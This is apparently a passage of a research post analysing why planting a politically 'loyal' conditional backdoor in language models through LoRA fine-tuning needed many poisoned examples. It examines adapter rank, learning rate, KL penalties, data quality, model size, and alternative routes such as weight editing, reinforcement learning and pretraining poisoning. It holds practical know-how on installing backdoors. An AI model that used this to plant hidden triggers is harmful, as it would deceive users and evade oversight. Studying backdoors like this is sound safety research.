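| BadNet | 84.9% | 90.9% |
| Sleeper Agent | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| VPI | 84.9% | 86.9% |

The rates are all multiples of 1/99, so the differences probably amount to two to six test prompts. In BERT, an older and smaller model, the difference was as large as 30 points on some tasks, and LoRA was again more resistant to backdoors.

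The earlier calculation for a single weight matrix suggests how a low rank could hinder harder behaviours in particular. With full fine-tuning, a step on input $x$ shifts the output for another input $x'$ in proportion to $x\cdot x'$. With LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so the first step changes only $B$, and the shift is proportional to

$$(Ax)\cdot(Ax')$$

Liang and colleagues base their theory on this difference. $A$ starts out random and reduces each input to $r$ numbers, which makes unrelated inputs look somewhat alike. Their apparent overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{r}$, or 0.25 at rank 16. This should do little to weaken the link between a fixed trigger and its payload, but it could make near misses harder to distinguish from the real condition. However, the errors differ between matrices and would average out to about 0.02 across the 196 that LoRA can adapt in the 7B model, so this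 effect is probably small if the adapters covered all of them.

None of these comparisons rules out a large effect on the number of examples. Thinking Machines found that loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in data. If each doubling of the data lowered the loss by 0.02, closing a gap of 0.1 would take five doublings, or 32 times as much data. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a slightly larger gap, with the final training loss on 10,000 instructions falling from 1.13 at rank 4 to 0.99 at rank 32. Some of that drop may come from memorisation, since the model saw each instruction three times.

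Repeating the loyalty training at a higher rank would test this explanation with little compute. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning on datasets of typical size.

Backdoors installed with full fine-tuning tend to survive later, unrelated training better than those installed with LoRA, though a higher LoRA rank narrows the difference. But how long a behaviour lasts is separate from how quickly a model learns it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices. Such a difference could affect how long a behaviour lasts without affecting how many examples are needed to install it.

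### Learning rate and batch size

The right learning rate for LoRA is uncertain. Thinking Machines tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The company's documentation, *LoRA Primer*, recommends 20 to 100 times the full fine-tuning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is.

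Lamerton and Roger used a learning rate of 0.0001 throughout. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 0.00002 to fully fine-tune a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Multiplying that rate by 10 gives 0.0002, and by 20 to 100 gives 0.0004 to 0.002. The learning rate used to train the loyalty could therefore have been 2 to 20 times too low, although 0.00002 may not have been the best rate for full fine-tuning.

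The low learning rate could have made the loyalty slower to install, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed fell by a factor of 4.5. The baseline also used the low rate, which may have slowed it more. Thinking Machines found tentative signs that LoRA runs of under about 100 steps need an even higher rate, about 15 times that of full fine-tuning. This may be because changes to LoRA's $A$ matrix have almost no effect until its $B$ matrix has grown from zero. A higher learning rate might therefore have widened the gap.

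LoRA can also do worse than full fine-tuning when batches are large. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's loss rose faster with batch size, whatever the rank. At a batch size of 32, the difference was small and shrank during training, so the batches of 8 in the loyalty experiment were unlikely to put LoRA at a disadvantage.

Small batches could still have inflated the count of poisoned examples if the result depends on how many training steps include at least one. With 65% of the data poisoned, a batch of 8 held about five poisoned conversations, and one might have worked nearly as well. The diluted models provide a partial test. At a poisoned share of 3.125%, about 22% of batches would contain at least one poisoned conversation, or about 43,000 of some 190,000 steps, compared with about 10,000 in the main run. Yet the activation rate was 55.5%, lower than the main model's 69.5%. The additional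 steps with poisoned data didn't help, either because activation had already levelled off or because the ordinary conversations counteracted the poisoned ones.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty can limit what a model learns. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found in two model families that a larger penalty generally reduced how much fine-tuning changed a model's alignment. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured the effect at several penalty weights in a Qwen model that learned misaligned behaviour from its training data.

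| KL weight | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1.0 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2.0 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5.0 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

A penalty weight of 0.5, which Lamerton and Roger also used, removed only about a ninth of the misaligned answers. The same weight can have a different effect in another set-up, because the effect depends on which text the penalty covers and how large the rest of the loss is.

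The loyalty's penalty covered only WildChat conversations, which made up 15% of the training signal, so it opposed the loyalty only to the extent that learning it changed the model's behaviour in ordinary chats. That behaviour changed very little. By the end of training, the three main models had drifted by 0.002 to 0.004 on the KL measure. The diluted models drifted by 0.021 to 0.024 under the same penalty, probably because they were also learning to imitate the ChatGPT responses in WildChat. A penalty weight of 0.5 evidently allows much more drift than learning the loyalty required.

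Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of each of their five backdoors with a penalty for moving away from the original model on inputs without the trigger. They conclude that all five can be trained this way, including the two that respond to the topic of the prompt. This makes it less likely that such a penalty prevents a model from learning a contextual condition, though it could still slow the learning. Repeating the loyalty training without the penalty would measure any slowdown.

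### Repeated, varied and uneven data

The loyalty models saw each conversation only once or twice, so the published figures can't separate the effect of new conversations from that of more training. If learning depends on the number of training steps, as *Homeopathic Learning* found for another behaviour, 2,000 poisoned conversations repeated 20 times should work about as well as 40,000 seen once. If the model needs to see many kinds of user to learn the condition, a model trained on the repeated set should do well on familiar conversations and badly on new ones.

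Some of the synthetic responses may not have shown the intended behaviour. Suppose a share $q$ of the examples teach the opposite of what the trainer intended, for instance because the assistant hedges where it should encourage. The average signal shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$ while the noise stays about the same, so the number of examples needed grows by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2q)^2}$$

If 20% of the examples are bad, training needs 2.8 times as many. The factor reaches 100 only when 45% are bad, and data that poor is very unlikely to have produced models as selective as these. Errors in the data therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, though they could account for a factor of two or three.

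Bad examples could also limit activation directly, since a model trained to imitate its data will reproduce the data's mistakes. If the assistant failed to encourage the user in 30% of the poisoned conversations, a model that imitated them perfectly would activate about 70% of the time. But it should then also activate no more than about 70% of the time on familiar conversations, and the blog post reports 93% on those for the 7B model.

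Lack of variety in the training data fits that pattern better. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty activate more reliably in unfamiliar conversations, but they did not test this. The success of Virtual Prompt Injection with little poisoned data makes it plausible. Retraining on the same prompts, with responses rewritten by a stronger model, would show how much response quality matters. Testing the effect of variety would require a separate run with more varied users.

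### The flat result across model sizes

The largest loyalty model has about 20 times as many weights as the smallest, but all three activated on about 70% of the test conversations. If Lamerton and Roger adapted every large matrix, the number of trained values also grew, from about 18 million to 134 million. A shortage of capacity in either the model or the adapter should have held back the smallest model most, so the similar activation rates are evidence against such a shortage. However, all three adapters had rank 16, so the rank itself, rather than the total number of trained values, could have limited all three models.

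The loyalty runs may also have ended well past the point where model size makes a difference. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 7B model reached full activation with 15 poisoned examples, while a 1.5B model reached only about 31%. Both had reached full activation by 25 examples, so a test at 25 would have shown no effect of size.

Other things the three runs had in common could have set the level at 70%:

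- **The data.** All three models learned from the same conversations, so they may have learned the same overly narrow version of the condition.
- **The test.** Some of Grok-4's conversations may not have shown extreme intent clearly enough for any of the models. This can't account for every failure, since the model trained without negatives reached 77%.
- **The learning rate.** Thinking Machines found that the best rate depends on a model's width, so a single rate may have suited some sizes better than others and hidden a benefit of scale.

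Judge error is a weaker explanation. If the judge's errors in the hand-labelled sample were typical, the true rate was nearer 60%, and the judge wrongly flagged a quarter of the conversations that did not show the behaviour. Such errors would shrink a true 10-point difference between two models to 7.5 points, which is not enough to make very different models look alike.

With 200 conversations per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about 9 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points. The three rates are also closer together than one would expect even from identical models. If the results were independent and each model's true rate were 70%, all three would fall within half a point of one another only about 1.5% of the time. This may be luck, but the models were tested on the same conversations and may have failed on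 the same ones, which would suggest that the data or the test limited their rates. Comparing the failures conversation by conversation would help to settle this.

### Other ways to install a conditional behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning has to teach a condition through examples, but someone with access to the weights can also edit them directly. Concept-ROT, which Grimes and colleagues published in 2024, makes a model answer harmful requests when a prompt involves a broad concept such as computer science. It makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix so that the model's existing representation of the concept leads to the new behaviour. Connecting a payload to a contextual condition that the model already represents can therefore take very little new structure, which is a further reason to doubt that rank 16 was too low in principle. But gradient training might not find such a change quickly,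 and a topic is a simpler condition than extreme intent that would help one politician.

Thinking Machines estimates that the usual reinforcement learning methods learn at most about 1 bit per attempt, because each attempt ends in a single reward, whereas supervised learning can get about 1 bit from every token. In one of their experiments, a model learned mathematics from about 320,000 attempts, or at most about 320,000 bits by this estimate. Reinforcement learning provides so little information that rank-1 LoRA was enough to match full fine-tuning.

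That single bit could still help teach a conditional behaviour, because a reward can depend only on whether the model encouraged the right user and refused the others, not on the exact wording. How much the model learns depends on how often it already does the right thing. If it shows the payload on 1% of attempts, the outcome of each attempt provides about 0.08 bits of information, and if it does so on 70%, about 0.88 bits. If it never shows the payload, it learns nothing. Lai and colleagues' experiments with planted tool calls don't show how many attempts it would take to install a contextual condition.

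Training documents can also describe a behaviour instead of demonstrating it. A sentence can state which users and which politician the condition covers, whereas a model trained on example conversations has to infer this from thousands of them. Written descriptions worked well in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, but the models in that paper trained on up to 100 million tokens of poisoned text, and their triggers were strings and file paths. It is therefore unknown whether a few documents could install a condition like the one for the loyalty.
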